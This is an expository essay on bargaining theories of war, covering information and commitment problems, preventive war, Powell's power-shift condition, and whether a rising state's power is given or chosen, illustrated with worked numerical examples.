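# Power shifts that are given and power shifts that are chosen in bargaining theories of war

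## How bargaining theory explains war

Bargaining theories of war treat war as a failed negotiation. Two states want the same thing, such as a province or control of a trade route, and they can either agree on a division or fight for the whole. In their survey of the field, *Causes of War*, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) credit the economist Thomas Schelling with this view of conflict. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he pointed out that enemies share an interest in avoiding damage even though each wants the larger share.

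The models usually represent each state as one decision-maker that weighs costs and benefits consistently. This leaves out leaders who deceive themselves, and leaders who enjoy the gains of a war while soldiers and taxpayers bear its costs. Both surely matter in practice, but the theorists set them aside to ask the narrower question of whether, and how, two clear-headed states could still end up fighting.

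### The puzzle and the bargaining range

War destroys lives and wealth, so both sides would do better to adopt its eventual settlement before fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon gave the resulting question its modern form: what stops them from doing so?

Suppose states A and B dispute a territory worth 1 to each of them. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and each side loses 0.1 from the fighting. A's expected payoff from war is then 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, and B's is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. These add up to only 0.8 because the fighting destroys 0.2. A prefers any peaceful division that gives it more than 0.5, and B prefers any that gives it more than 0.3, leaving A less than 0.7. So both states prefer any division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 to war.

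The bargaining range is the set of peaceful divisions that both states prefer to war. If A wins with probability p and war costs the two sides c_A and c_B, A's share in this range runs from p − c_A to p + c_B, so the width of the range equals the total cost of the war. A change in A's strength moves the range but does not change its width. If war costs each side 0.1, raising A's chance of winning to 0.8 moves the range to between 0.7 and 0.9, which is still 0.2 wide. Relative power therefore affects how much each state gets, but does not by itself give either a reason to fight.

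Several familiar explanations of war don't explain why states fight when a settlement would leave both better off. One is that a state attacks when it expects to gain. Suppose A holds only 0.2 of the territory and war would bring it 0.5. A then has a reason to threaten war, but B would rather hand over enough territory to bring A to 0.6 than fight, since that leaves B with 0.4 instead of 0.3. Another explanation is anarchy, which in this literature means the absence of any authority above states that could enforce the law. Anarchy allows states to fight, but Fearon objects that it does not by itself explain why they would choose fighting over a settlement.

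The result needs three assumptions. First, there must be some true probability that A would win, even if the two governments estimate it differently. Second, each state must like half the prize for certain at least as much as an even chance of all or nothing. If the states dislike risk, the range is wider still. Third, it must be possible to divide the prize.

### Reasoning backwards, and valuing the future

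The bargaining range shows that acceptable deals exist. To predict which deal the states reach, a theorist has to specify what each state can do and in what order. In the simplest model, A makes one demand, and B either accepts it or goes to war.

Game theorists solve such a problem by backward induction, starting from the last decision and working towards the first. Here B moves last. War is worth 0.3 to B, so B will accept any demand up to 0.7, which leaves it at least 0.3. A foresees this and demands 0.7. B accepts, there is no war, and A gets everything the two sides save by not fighting.

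That pair of plans is an equilibrium because neither state could do better by changing only its own plan. Backward induction also rules out equilibria that rest on empty threats. Suppose B announces that it will fight over any demand above 0.55. If A believed this, it would demand 0.55 and B would get 0.45. But if A demanded 0.6 anyway, B would get 0.4 by giving in and 0.3 by fighting, so it would give in. A therefore has no reason to believe the announcement.

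Most of the interesting cases extend over time, and models of these cases need a discount factor, δ, which is the weight between 0 and 1 that a state gives to the next period relative to the present one. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 1 is worth 0.9 today if it comes next year and 0.81 if it comes the year after. A payoff of 1 every year, starting now, is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. A state with a high δ is patient, so it has more to fear from a settlement whose terms will worsen for it later.

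### Information problems

Suppose a seller would take 8,000 for a used car and a buyer would pay up to 9,000. Any price in between suits both. But the buyer claims that 7,500 is the limit, the seller insists on 9,500, and after an hour the buyer leaves. Both acted reasonably. Each had a reason to hide the true limit and knew that the other did too, so neither could put much trust in what the other said.

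States face the same difficulty. Suppose B knows what a war would cost it, but A knows only that the cost is either 0.1, as before, or 0.3. A can demand 0.7, which B accepts in either case, or 0.9, which B accepts only if its costs are high. If B refuses, they fight a war worth 0.5 to A. The larger demand is better for A on average if high costs are more likely than low ones. If the chance of high costs is three in four, for example, it brings A an average of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8, compared with a certain 0.7. A therefore demands 0.9, and one time in four this leads to a war that both sides would have preferred to avoid.

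A disagreement about strength can also prevent a settlement. Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 0.6, B puts A's chance at 0.3, and war would cost each side 0.1 of a prize worth 1. A then wants at least 0.5 of the prize and B wants at least 0.6, so no division satisfies both. Fearon argues that two fully rational governments with the same evidence should reach the same estimate, so such a disagreement must come from something that one side knows and the other does not.

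A cannot learn B's costs by asking, because a B with high costs gains by claiming to have low ones. Fearon proves that when B can make any claim without penalty, and A does not pick its demands at random, A makes the same demand whatever B announces and the risk of war does not change. To convince A, B has to do something that a less determined state would not risk, such as mobilising troops, and such moves can themselves lead to war. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning made little impression in Berlin, where Secretary of State Jagow had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

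The war between Russia and Japan in 1904 shows how private knowledge of strength can lead to war. Russia's leaders thought victory nearly certain and refused to compromise. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at about even if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence and knew how far its own army had improved, but it could not use that knowledge in negotiations. The Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims of strength, and explaining how Japan meant to win would have ruined the plan.

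The information problem is real, but Fearon acknowledges a gap in the evidence. If hidden strength often mattered, leaders who met a stubborn opponent should sometimes conclude that they were less likely to win than they had thought. Fearon knew of no clear case of this in any crisis, although leaders do often revise their view of an opponent's willingness to fight.

Powell's (2006) *War as a Commitment Problem* raises a more basic objection to the standard information models, in which a state that knew exactly what its opponent required would always rather concede it than fight. Britain in the late 1930s does not fit these models. Its leaders made concessions at first, when they were deeply unsure of Hitler's aims, and became more willing to fight as they grew surer of what he wanted. Long civil wars are also hard to explain this way. Of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, seventy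 lasted at least five years, by which time the fighters usually know each other's strength quite well. Ignorance may explain why such wars start but not why they continue.

### Commitment problems

Someone rents an empty shop and considers spending their savings to turn it into a café. Once they have installed the ovens and counters, moving out would ruin them, so the landlord could double the rent. Both would gain from a promise to keep the rent steady. The tenant will open the café if a lease makes that promise enforceable in court, but will otherwise keep the money in the bank, foreseeing that the landlord will be tempted to raise the rent.

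This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it. No court can enforce agreements between states. If A's chance of winning a war in the example is 0.6 this year but will be 0.9 next year, A could promise never to ask for more than 0.6 of the territory, and both states would prefer this to war if A kept its promise. But next year war will be worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 to A and nothing to B, so A will be able to demand everything. B can foresee this, and if the coming loss is large enough compared with the cost of fighting (Powell gives an exact condition), B attacks now.

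Each state here understands the other's motives perfectly and knows the odds. A need not be especially greedy or hostile, because B's distrust comes from the position A will be in. Better diplomacy or intelligence might solve an information problem, but it would not help here.

Fearon also suggested, with less conviction, that bargaining can fail because the prize cannot be divided, as when two princes both claim the throne of Spain. He thought such cases rare, because states can usually add money or other issues to the deal. Powell goes further and argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. Suppose that A or B must have the whole territory, and that A would win a war with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. After the costs of fighting, war is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B. If the states instead drew lots with the same odds, their expected payoffs would be 0.6 and 0.4.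 So a better deal exists even when the prize is indivisible, but the loser of the draw can refuse to hand over the territory and fight after all. Powell compares the draw to binding arbitration, which saves both parties the expense of a trial only if the loser cannot go to court anyway.

Most theorists now read indivisible prizes this way, and the logic is hard to fault if we assume that both sides would accept a binding lottery. But Baliga and Sjöström observe that pride or ideology can lead the parties to refuse any lottery, which seems quite likely when the prize is a holy site.

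### Preventive war and pre-emptive attack

People often use "preventive" and "pre-emptive" interchangeably. A state starts a preventive war to stop a future loss of relative power, and it launches a pre-emptive attack to forestall an attack it believes is imminent. *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (Levy 1987) illustrates the difference with two Israeli operations. Israel's 1981 raid on an Iraqi nuclear reactor was preventive because it targeted a capability Iraq did not yet have, while its 1967 strike on Egyptian airfields was pre-emptive.

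Pre-emption depends on an advantage to striking first. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers in a town without a sheriff. Each would rather live in peace than face the other in a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose A wins with probability 0.75 if it attacks and 0.45 if B attacks first. A now needs more than 0.65 to leave B alone. B wins with probability 0.55 if it strikes first, so it needs more than 0.45. The two demands add up to 1.1, which is more than the whole. Both sides still prefer some divisions to a war, but no division lasts because each leaves at least one side tempted to strike first.

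Fearon doubts that pre-emption alone has caused many wars. European leaders in 1914 held extreme views about the value of attacking first, yet they had lived at peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks it more plausible that a first-strike advantage narrows the bargaining range and leaves less room for other mistakes.

Preventive motives look more common. The historian A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Levy writes instead of a preventive motivation, one cause among several, which is probably the safer description. In Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger, not necessarily a future attack.

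### The older theory of rising states

Political scientists had connected war with rising states long before anyone wrote down a bargaining model. Power transition theory, which goes back to A. F. K. Organski's work of 1958, pictures the world as a hierarchy under a dominant state that maintains the international order. In E-International Relations' summary of the theory, the risk of war is highest when a dissatisfied rising state has caught up with the dominant one or even overtaken it. Gilpin, building on the Greek historian Thucydides, likewise traced the great wars over leadership to fundamental changes in the international system. *A Theory of Power Wars* (Herrera, Morelli and Nunnari 2019) describes a dispute over which side attacks first. Organski and his co-author Jacek Kugler expected the weaker state to attack once it had grown stronger, while Gilpin expected the dominant state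 to attack preventively. Levy leans towards Gilpin because he thinks a narrowing gap changes the stronger state's incentives more than the challenger's. The question stayed open in large part because the early versions of the theory contained neither bargaining nor the costs of war, so they gave one side a reason to attack without showing why the other could not prevent the attack by making concessions.

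In *The Past and Future of War*, Lebow examines wars since 1648 and finds that rising and dominant powers fought far more often for standing than for security or material gain. He concludes that the record supports neither power transition theory nor the rationalist theories. This is a serious objection to power transition theory but a weaker one to the bargaining models, because states can bargain over standing, and one would still need to explain why they failed to settle. The finding does suggest that what states bargain over may often be harder to divide than territory, or harder to make up for with other concessions.

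Power transition theory and the classic bargaining models also both treat a state's rise as something that simply happens. One economy grows faster than another, the balance of power shifts, and the states have to cope with the result. Herrera and colleagues note that standard theories of how wars begin take relative power as given, and that only a few models treat it as something states decide. Yet governments choose much of what makes a state powerful, such as fleets and weapons programmes, and a government that expects its programme to provoke an attack can decide not to start it. A state whose population is growing has no such choice. Does it matter for war whether a rise is chosen or simply happens?

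## When the rival's rise is given

The classic models assume a rise in one state's power that neither state can influence. The rising state would rather not fight while it is still weak, so it has good reason to offer its declining rival concessions in exchange for peace. Whether war breaks out depends on how much the rising state can concede.

### A two-year example

T is the rising state, the target of a possible preventive attack, and D is the declining state. They have a prize worth 1 to divide this year and another worth 1 next year. If they fight this year, T gets w_T(0) = 0.2, D gets w_D(0) = 0.6, and the fighting destroys the remaining 0.2. The 0 in brackets stands for T's old strength. Unless a war this year keeps T at that strength, T will be stronger next year, and a war then will be worth w_T(1) = 0.7 to it. Both states discount next year's payoffs by a factor of δ = 0.9.

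Backward induction starts with next year. D makes the offers, and T accepts anything at least as good as war. If T has grown, D has to give it 0.7 and keeps 0.3. If a war has held T back, D has to give it only 0.2 and keeps 0.8.

The best peace D could hope for would bring it the whole prize this year and 0.3 next year:

1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 1.27

War brings it 0.6 this year and 0.8 next year:

0.6 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.32

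D therefore attacks, although it knows exactly how strong T is and will become. T would let D have the whole prize this year to avoid war, because waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 to T and war only 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.38. But T cannot offer more than the whole prize, and even that would not stop D from attacking.

Both states could do better than war, since peace is worth 1.9 to the two of them together and war only 1.7. If D could count on 0.36 next year instead of 0.3, it would prefer peace, and T would still have 0.64. But the commitment problem arises again, because next year T could get 0.7 by threatening war.

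If T's rise is smaller, so that w_T(1) = 0.35, D can keep 0.65 next year. T's share next year is worth only 0.9 × 0.35 = 0.315 to it now, less than the 0.38 it could get from war, so D must also give it 0.065 this year. D then gets 0.935 + 0.9 × 0.65 = 1.52, more than the 1.32 from fighting, so there is no war. With the other numbers fixed, D attacks only if w_T(1) is above about 0.64.

In the first case D falls 0.05 short of what it needs, while T would give up as much as 0.25 on top of this year's prize to be left alone. If T could borrow 0.1 from a third country and pass it on to D, the war would not happen. Powell's *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* describes this as a kind of liquidity constraint, which foreign aid or access to capital markets might relieve. The constraint is tighter in bad years, when there is less to hand over.

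### Powell's condition

The general version has no final year. A prize of 1 arrives in every period, for ever. In Powell's notation state 1 is rising and state 2 is declining, and the other symbols are these:

- δ is the discount factor, which both states share.
- B is the present value of all the prizes, 1/(1 − δ).
- M1(t) is the payoff that state 1 can guarantee itself from period t onwards, whatever state 2 does. Here it is the payoff from going to war in period t.
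- M2(t) is the same for state 2, and M1(t+1) is what state 1 will be able to guarantee itself one period later.

To keep the peace, state 1 has to offer state 2 at least M2(t). It can give up the whole of the current prize, which is 1. From the next period on, it will never accept less than M1(t+1), so state 2 can count on at most B − M1(t+1), which is worth δ[B − M1(t+1)] today. War is therefore unavoidable if

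M2(t) > 1 + δ[B − M1(t+1)]

Because 1 + δB equals B, we can rearrange this and subtract M1(t) from both sides to get

δM1(t+1) − M1(t) > B − [M1(t) + M2(t)]

The left side is Powell's measure of how far power shifts towards state 1 from one period to the next. The right side is the surplus from peace, which is the total to be divided minus what the two states could secure by fighting. War follows when the shift per period exceeds this surplus. The two-year example meets this condition, since the left side is 0.63 − 0.38 = 0.25 and the right side is 1.9 − 1.7 = 0.2.

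Fearon's original model of preventive war is a special case. The rising state's chance of winning increases once, permanently, by Δ. War destroys a fraction d of the prize in every period. If the states are very patient, war follows when Δ(1 − d) > d. With d = 0.2, war requires the chance of winning to rise by more than 25 percentage points in a single period.

Ordinary economic growth comes nowhere near that. Suppose that two equal states each win with a probability equal to their share of joint resources, and one of them grows 5% a year while the other stands still. After a year its chance of winning has risen from 50% to about 51%, and it needs more than twenty years to reach 75%. Large and rapid shifts from growth alone are rare, as Monteiro notes in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*

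Powell finds the same pattern within states, in Acemoglu and Robinson's account of coups. There, a government of the poor would like to buy off a rich elite with low taxes, but the elite can threaten a coup only in hard times. The elite knows that taxes will go up again once the economy recovers, so it seizes power while it can.

### Why it matters how weak the rising state is

Powell's measure of the shift behaves oddly in the example with the smaller rise. T grows from 0.2 to 0.35, yet the left side of the condition is 0.315 − 0.38, which is negative. This happens because M1(t) covers this year and next, whereas M1(t+1) covers only next year. Debs (2024), in *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance*, points out that the left side mixes the change in power with the rising state's initial strength, and he separates the two:

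δ[M1(t+1) − M1(t)] > (1 − δ)M1(t) + (B − [M1(t) + M2(t)])

The left side now contains only the change in power. If we hold that change and the surplus fixed, a lower M1(t) makes the right side smaller and war more likely.

The two-year example shows why. Peace can bring D at most 1 this year, against 0.6 from war, so D can gain at most 0.4 from peace. Half of that is the 0.2 that fighting would destroy, and the other half is the 0.2 that T could have won by fighting. D's loss next year would be 0.9 × (0.7 − 0.2) = 0.45, which is more than 0.4, so D attacks. A state that is weak now has little to give up now, so it cannot compensate its rival for a large future loss.

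If T's strength starts at 0.3 instead of 0.2, and its gain in strength and the cost of war are unchanged, then w_D(0) = 0.5 and w_T(1) = 0.8. Peace is then worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 1.18 to D, and war is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 1.13, so D no longer attacks.

In the bargaining model, a jump in power of a given size is more dangerous when the rising state starts from further behind. Debs makes this point in a footnote to a working paper on why very unequal states fight, though his main explanation there is a different one. The point is in tension with power transition theory, which expects the greatest danger when the challenger has nearly caught up. Its practical importance is less clear, since a weak state has to grow much faster than a strong one to gain the same amount of power.

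### Slow rises

Powell's condition is sufficient for war, but war can still occur if the condition does not hold in any one period. *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (Krainin 2017) shows that slow shifts can also cause war if they persist, sometimes after a delay.

A rise spread over several years can lead D to attack even when no single year's change comes close to meeting Powell's condition. Let δ = 0.98, so that a prize of 1 every year is worth 50 today, and let war destroy a fifth of the prize. T's chance of winning is 0.2 now and rises by 0.1 a year for six years. War today is worth 0.8 × 0.8 × 50 = 32 to D. If D looks only one year ahead, it has no reason to fight, because peace could still bring it as much as 38.2. But in three years T will be able to secure 0.5 × 0.8 × 50 = 20 by fighting. Even if D takes the whole prize every year until then, peace cannot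 bring it more than about 31.2 in today's terms, which is less than 32, so D attacks now.

If the steep part of the rise is some years away, D may do better to collect concessions for a while and attack shortly before T's power starts to grow quickly. If D were less patient, with δ = 0.9 instead of 0.98, it would not fight over the same six-year rise, because most of its losses would be too far in the future to outweigh what it could collect in the meantime.

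This makes the theory more useful for rivalries between large economies, where change takes decades. It also makes the theory harder to refute, because a war twenty years into a slow rise fits it about as well as one at the start.

### Uncertain rises

So far D has known exactly how strong T would become, but real governments have to guess. In *Peaceful Uncertainty*, Bas and Schub (2017) build a model in which states estimate future power shifts from their own and their rivals' past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause wars in this model, but fewer than earlier models predict. A sudden change in the balance that seems to open a window of opportunity is therefore less dangerous than it looks. Bas and Schub also report that data on power shifts and interstate wars support the model.

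In the two-year example, uncertainty about T's rise can prevent war. Suppose T will either rise to 0.7 or stay at 0.2. D attacks only if T's expected war payoff next year exceeds about 0.64, so D must be at least 89% sure of the rise. At 85%, it waits. The threshold is this high because even a certain rise to 0.7 is barely enough to cause war.

Uncertainty does not always prevent war. If T is equally likely to reach 0.35 or 0.95, the average is 0.65 and D attacks, even though half the time the rise would have been small enough for D to accept. The peaceful result in *Peaceful Uncertainty* probably depends on how states form their estimates. A government that gives weight to the past will treat part of a sudden jump as temporary, so it will expect a smaller shift than a government that assumes the whole jump will last.

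A rising state may also be able to exploit the uncertainty. The dissertation *Essays on Power Shifts, Information Uncertainty and International Conflict* models a rising state that stalls negotiations until its rise is complete. Because talks often drag on for innocent reasons, the declining state cannot always tell whether its rival is stalling, so it sometimes tolerates the delay until its chance to act has gone.

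### What the war has to settle

*The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev 2007) raises a more basic objection. If a commitment problem causes a war, the fighting must solve that problem, or the two sides could not make peace afterwards. Destroying one side would solve it, but by the paper's count, 67 of the 104 interstate wars between 1816 and 1991 ended short of total military victory. If states can settle while the problem persists, it is hard to see how the problem could have caused the war.

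Their own answer comes from a model of surprise attack. Two states hold stocks of resources and dispute a prize. In each round they can agree on how to divide everything they hold, and then each decides whether to attack. A battle uses up both states' resources and may cause one of them to collapse, but a state that attacks a peaceful opponent runs no risk of collapse in that battle. Powell treats this kind of advantage as a shift in power too, because a state that holds back lets its rival strike first. Each state is therefore tempted to break any settlement, and only the prospect of a long and destructive war can restrain it.

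Suppose that two states are equally able to keep fighting, and that each battle has a 30% chance of making one of them collapse. By Leventoğlu and Slantchev's formula, they cannot make peace while their joint resources would last for twelve or more battles, because a successful surprise attack would win too much. Fighting solves this commitment problem by destroying what such an attack could win. Once the remaining resources would last for only eleven battles, a threat to fight to the end is enough to deter an attack. Two states that began with resources for fifteen battles would therefore fight four and then settle, unless one of them collapsed first.

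In that calculation, the states can threaten to fight to the finish, but Leventoğlu and Slantchev doubt that anyone would believe the threat, because both sides would rather reopen negotiations than carry it out. In their analysis, this means the states can make peace only at particular moments, and by then both may be worse off than if they had given up the whole prize at the start.

Leventoğlu and Slantchev conclude that large, rapid shifts in power are not sufficient to cause war. Their disagreement with Powell is narrower than this suggests, because they describe their condition for war as analogous to his, and he lists their model among those that follow the same logic. They add that the size of the shift depends partly on what the states can threaten to do, so a large advantage from surprise may not be enough to cause a war.

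The requirement that a war settle something is harder to drop. In the two-year example, D's attack makes sense only because it keeps T weak. If T grew just as strong after a war as it would in peace, D would get 0.6 this year and 0.3 next year. That is worth 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.87, less than the 1.27 D could get from peace, so D would not attack.

The example assumes that war stops the rise. This is reasonable if the rise depends on something an attack can destroy, like the Iraqi reactor that Israel bombed in 1981. It is much less reasonable if the rise comes from a growing population or a productive economy, unless the attacker intends to occupy the country or break it up.

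A state can also have a motive for war without any shift in power. In Powell's account, a state that can deter its rival indefinitely only at great expense may prefer to fight once and save the money afterwards. If the states are very patient, at least one of them prefers war whenever war destroys less of the prize than the two spend on arms. President Eisenhower had a similar worry in 1953, when he wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. He also wrote that the country might have to consider starting a war at the best moment it could choose.

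### The evidence

The theory is hard to test because preventive war depends on what leaders expect, and most data record only the power that states had. Later changes in the balance of power do not show what leaders expected, because leaders could not have known the outcome and any war that took place may have caused the change.

Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, tried to measure expectations. They built a statistical model to forecast states' future power and used the forecasts as a stand-in for what leaders expected. They then looked at pairs of states and found that as one state's expected future chance of winning a war rose, the other became more likely to attack it.

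This is better evidence than a correlation with later changes in power, but a statistical forecast is not the same as a leader's belief, and governments have often misjudged their rivals badly. The result also shows only that war becomes more likely as the expected shift grows. Powell's condition compares the shift with the surplus that peace would save, so testing it would require a measure of how costly each side expected the war to be.

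The other statistical support comes from less closely related subjects. Powell thinks the strongest is de Figueiredo's study of American state politics. A party that controls a legislature but expects to lose it has a reason to give the governor a line-item veto, the power to strike single items from a budget, if it expects to hold the governorship for longer. De Figueiredo's data support this prediction. But Powell gives the finding limited weight outside settings with strong institutions, because a few seats can transfer control of a legislature overnight and nothing quite like that happens between countries.

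For civil wars, he cites Fearon and Laitin, who studied thirty cases drawn at random from the 139 civil wars that had begun since 1945. Changes in foreign support for one side tended to coincide with the end of the war, and most of these changes did not seem to result from events within the war. This fits the idea that outside shifts in power matter, although it concerns how wars end more than how they begin.

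Powell also had doubts about his own condition, which requires a very large shift in power. A state that sees such a shift coming can move spending from consumption to arms, which should offset at least part of the change. He thought theorists needed to explain where these shifts come from and to treat power as something states partly choose.

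## What makes a power shift given or chosen

A power shift is endogenous in a model if a player decides to bring it about and that decision depends on how the player expects the others to react. Otherwise, the shift is exogenous.

A power shift counts as chosen only if the threat of war could change the decision behind it. Suppose a government builds a navy to keep its shipyards open before an election, and would build it whatever its neighbours did. A neighbour cannot stop the navy by threatening war, so for that neighbour the shift is given, just as it would be if it came from population growth. If the government would cancel the ships to avoid a war, the shift is chosen, and a model that treats it as given leaves out the possibility that a threat can stop it.

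The same rise in power can be exogenous in one model and endogenous in another. An essay on OUPblog, the blog of Oxford University Press, describes the Trans-Siberian Railway as a Russian choice about how much power to have in East Asia. The railway let Russia send forces across Manchuria and into Korea, and it helped prompt Japan's attack in 1904. A model that begins in 1903, with the line almost finished, can take Russia's growing strength as given, so Japan only has to decide whether to fight now or later. But a model that begins in 1891, when construction started, has to explain why Russia built the line when Japan could see it being built and might go to war over it. The essay mentions an explanation by Streich and Levy that rests on private information. Russia's leaders were so sure of winning that they may not have expected Japan to attack at all.

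Treating a state's rise in power as given is reasonable once nobody can reverse the decision behind it, but misleading while the state could still choose to stop.

### Three ways to choose power

States can shift power by bargaining over things that confer it. A mountain pass, for example, is valuable as territory and also makes the next war easier for whoever holds it. If B gives the pass to A to avoid a war this year, A will be able to demand more next year. Powell treats bargaining over such things as one of three important kinds of commitment problem, alongside preventive war and pre-emptive attack. This kind of shift needs the consent of the state that loses power, since A gets the pass peacefully only if B hands it over. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) and *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011) both analyse the possibility that states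 can trade power away to keep the peace.

States can also buy arms, and in some models the arms take effect at once. In *Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars*, Jackson and Morelli (2009) study two countries that each decide how much to spend on weapons instead of consumption. Each then sees what the other has bought, and either can attack. All of this happens within a single period, so neither country can attack between the other's decision to arm and the arrival of its weapons.

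If the cost of war is neither very low nor very high, this model always leaves some chance of war. Suppose both countries are armed well enough to deter each other. Either could cut its spending slightly and still deter the other, so the arrangement does not last. But if both cut far enough, one of them gains by arming heavily and attacking. Each country therefore has to vary its arms level unpredictably. Sometimes it arms lightly, as a "dove", and risks being attacked. Sometimes it arms heavily, as a "hawk", and attacks if the other turns out to be weak. Sometimes it picks a level in between, which is not the best choice against a dove but is enough to deter a hawk.

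In the model, war becomes less frequent when extra weapons do more to raise a country's chance of winning, because the two countries are more likely to choose arms that offset each other. They may still be worse off overall, since they can end up spending more on weapons.

This is only partly because the countries choose their own power. In the basic version they also cannot bargain, so a weak country has no way to buy off a strong one. When Jackson and Morelli add a chance for the countries to sign a binding settlement after arming, peace becomes more likely, but the countries' levels of arms also become more unequal. Timing matters too. In an earlier model by Powell, countries take turns arming, and each knows that the other can respond before it can adjust its own arms again. They arm enough to deter each other, and peace lasts for ever.

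Most major weapons take time to build, so in a third kind of model the state invests now and gets the capability later. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) bases its theory on such investments. The delay gives the rival time to attack before the capability exists. In the two-year example, war is worth 0.6 to D while T is still weak. If D waits until T's war payoff has risen to 0.7, and fighting still destroys 0.2, war is worth only 0.1 to D.

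If T's new weapons appeared at once, D would learn of them only after the value of war to D had fallen to 0.1. If the weapons arrive after a delay, D can still get 0.6 by attacking once T has started, as long as D notices in time. D can therefore threaten to attack if T invests, and T has to consider that threat before it begins. D has the same opportunity to attack when T's rise is given, but the threat can't deter T because T doesn't choose whether to rise.

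### How many large shifts are chosen

Debs and Monteiro argue that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investments rather than economic growth. If they are right, the classic models describe the less common case.

The claim is plausible, because ordinary growth takes decades to shift the balance of power much, whereas a government can change its armed forces much faster. In a world of two equal states, if one doubles its army and its military budget in a year, its share of military power rises from 50% to about 67%.

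The same build-up looks much smaller on the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), the standard measure of national power. The index averages a state's share of the world's population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military spending. The state's score rises only to about 56%, because the four non-military components have not changed.

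So the argument depends on which measure is closer to what governments care about. If the full index is closer, even a dramatic build-up changes the balance only modestly. The military components are probably the better guide to a short war fought with existing forces, while steel and population matter more in a long war.

Powell's condition for war concerns the change in power from one period to the next, which draws attention to sudden build-ups. But Krainin's work on long-term shifts suggests that gradual growth can also cause war, even if it produces a rise of only one percentage point a year for thirty years.

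Another problem is that a state's share of an index doesn't measure its chance of winning. Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, found that the usual ratio of two states' CINC scores is "barely better than random guessing" at predicting how military disputes end. They used machine learning to build a far more accurate measure from the same underlying data. The components seem to contain useful information that the simple ratio captures poorly. A ratio for two states also ignores their allies, who often strongly affect who wins.

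A jump in spending may also do little to change a rival's behaviour. Benmelech and Monteiro (2025; a different Monteiro) find in *Military Spending and War* that higher military spending reduces conflict, but that even sharp increases deter only a little more. This evidence about relative power is indirect, since a state can become much stronger even if its rivals had no plans to attack it, but it is a reason not to treat every jump in military spending as a large change in what a state could win by fighting.

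Military spending may also be a response to a threat. If France doubles its army because it fears Germany, the increase fits the definition of an endogenous shift, because France chose it based on what Germany might do. But France may only be making up for German growth, and then the increase reduces the overall change in power.

The claim is therefore most convincing for sudden changes in the military balance. When the balance of forces between two major powers at peace changes sharply within a year, the most likely reason is that a government decided to change its forces. But many such decisions may have carried no risk of war, and a rival may have had no way to prevent them.

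### Growth, leaders and alliances

Whether a shift is in economic or military power is only a rough guide to whether it is given or chosen. A government that subsidises its steel industry has made a decision, but it may be seeking prosperity and would go ahead whatever its rivals think. Those rivals can then treat the resulting growth as exogenous. If the same government would close an armaments plant to avoid a war, the power it gets from that plant is endogenous. One policy often produces both kinds of shift, and an outsider may find it hard to tell which parts of the policy the government would give up.

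Growth can also depend on what the rival does. In *Growth, Import Dependence and War*, Bonfatti and O'Rourke (2014) argue that a country that is catching up may attack first if it depends on strategic imports, whereas in the usual theory the leading power attacks. Their starting example is Japan's attack on the West in 1941. Japan relied on foreign oil, and the United States had cut off its supply that summer. In a model where the leading power can impose an embargo, the other country's growth is endogenous even if that country would never choose to stop growing. Bonfatti and O'Rourke call such wars pre-emptive, but a war fought for fear of losing supplies is closer to the usual meaning of preventive war.

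A change of leader can also shift power, if the new leader is better at running a war or more willing to bear its costs. Theorists would normally take the shift from a king's death as given, because no player in a standard model chooses when he dies. Voters do choose a leader in an election, but they are not usually players in the model and may not be thinking about foreign reactions. If a generous settlement from the rival would keep a moderate leader in office, however, the rival's offer this year helps determine whom it faces next year, and the shift is endogenous. If no offer would be enough, the rival may attack while the moderate is still in power, even though it knows the moderate wants peace.

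A new alliance is a clearer example of a chosen shift, although no state can make the choice alone. *Commitment Problems in Alliance Formation* (Benson and Smith 2021) models one state offering an alliance to another, which can accept or refuse. Their common enemy sees the decision. The alliance strengthens its members only once it is in force, which may take time because armies have to learn to work together and governments get distracted by problems at home. The members choose whether to form the alliance but do not fully control how long it takes, so the shift is partly chosen and partly given.

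Before the alliance takes effect, the enemy can go to war to try to prevent it. The allies can sometimes avoid war by making concessions first or by limiting what the alliance will do. Benson and Smith read the 1990 negotiations over German unification this way. The Soviet Union accepted a united Germany in NATO in return for concessions that included large loans. The timetable for Soviet withdrawal and the limits on NATO troops also helped make the deal possible.

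If such a deal is impossible, the allies may still go ahead. Suppose each attempt to put the alliance into force has a 90% chance of succeeding before the enemy can respond. The enemy would like to stop the alliance but will usually be too late. If the chance is only 10%, the enemy will probably have time to attack, but it has less reason to hurry, because the alliance will take ten attempts on average to come into force. Benson and Smith conclude that preventive war is unlikely under the conditions that make it most attractive.

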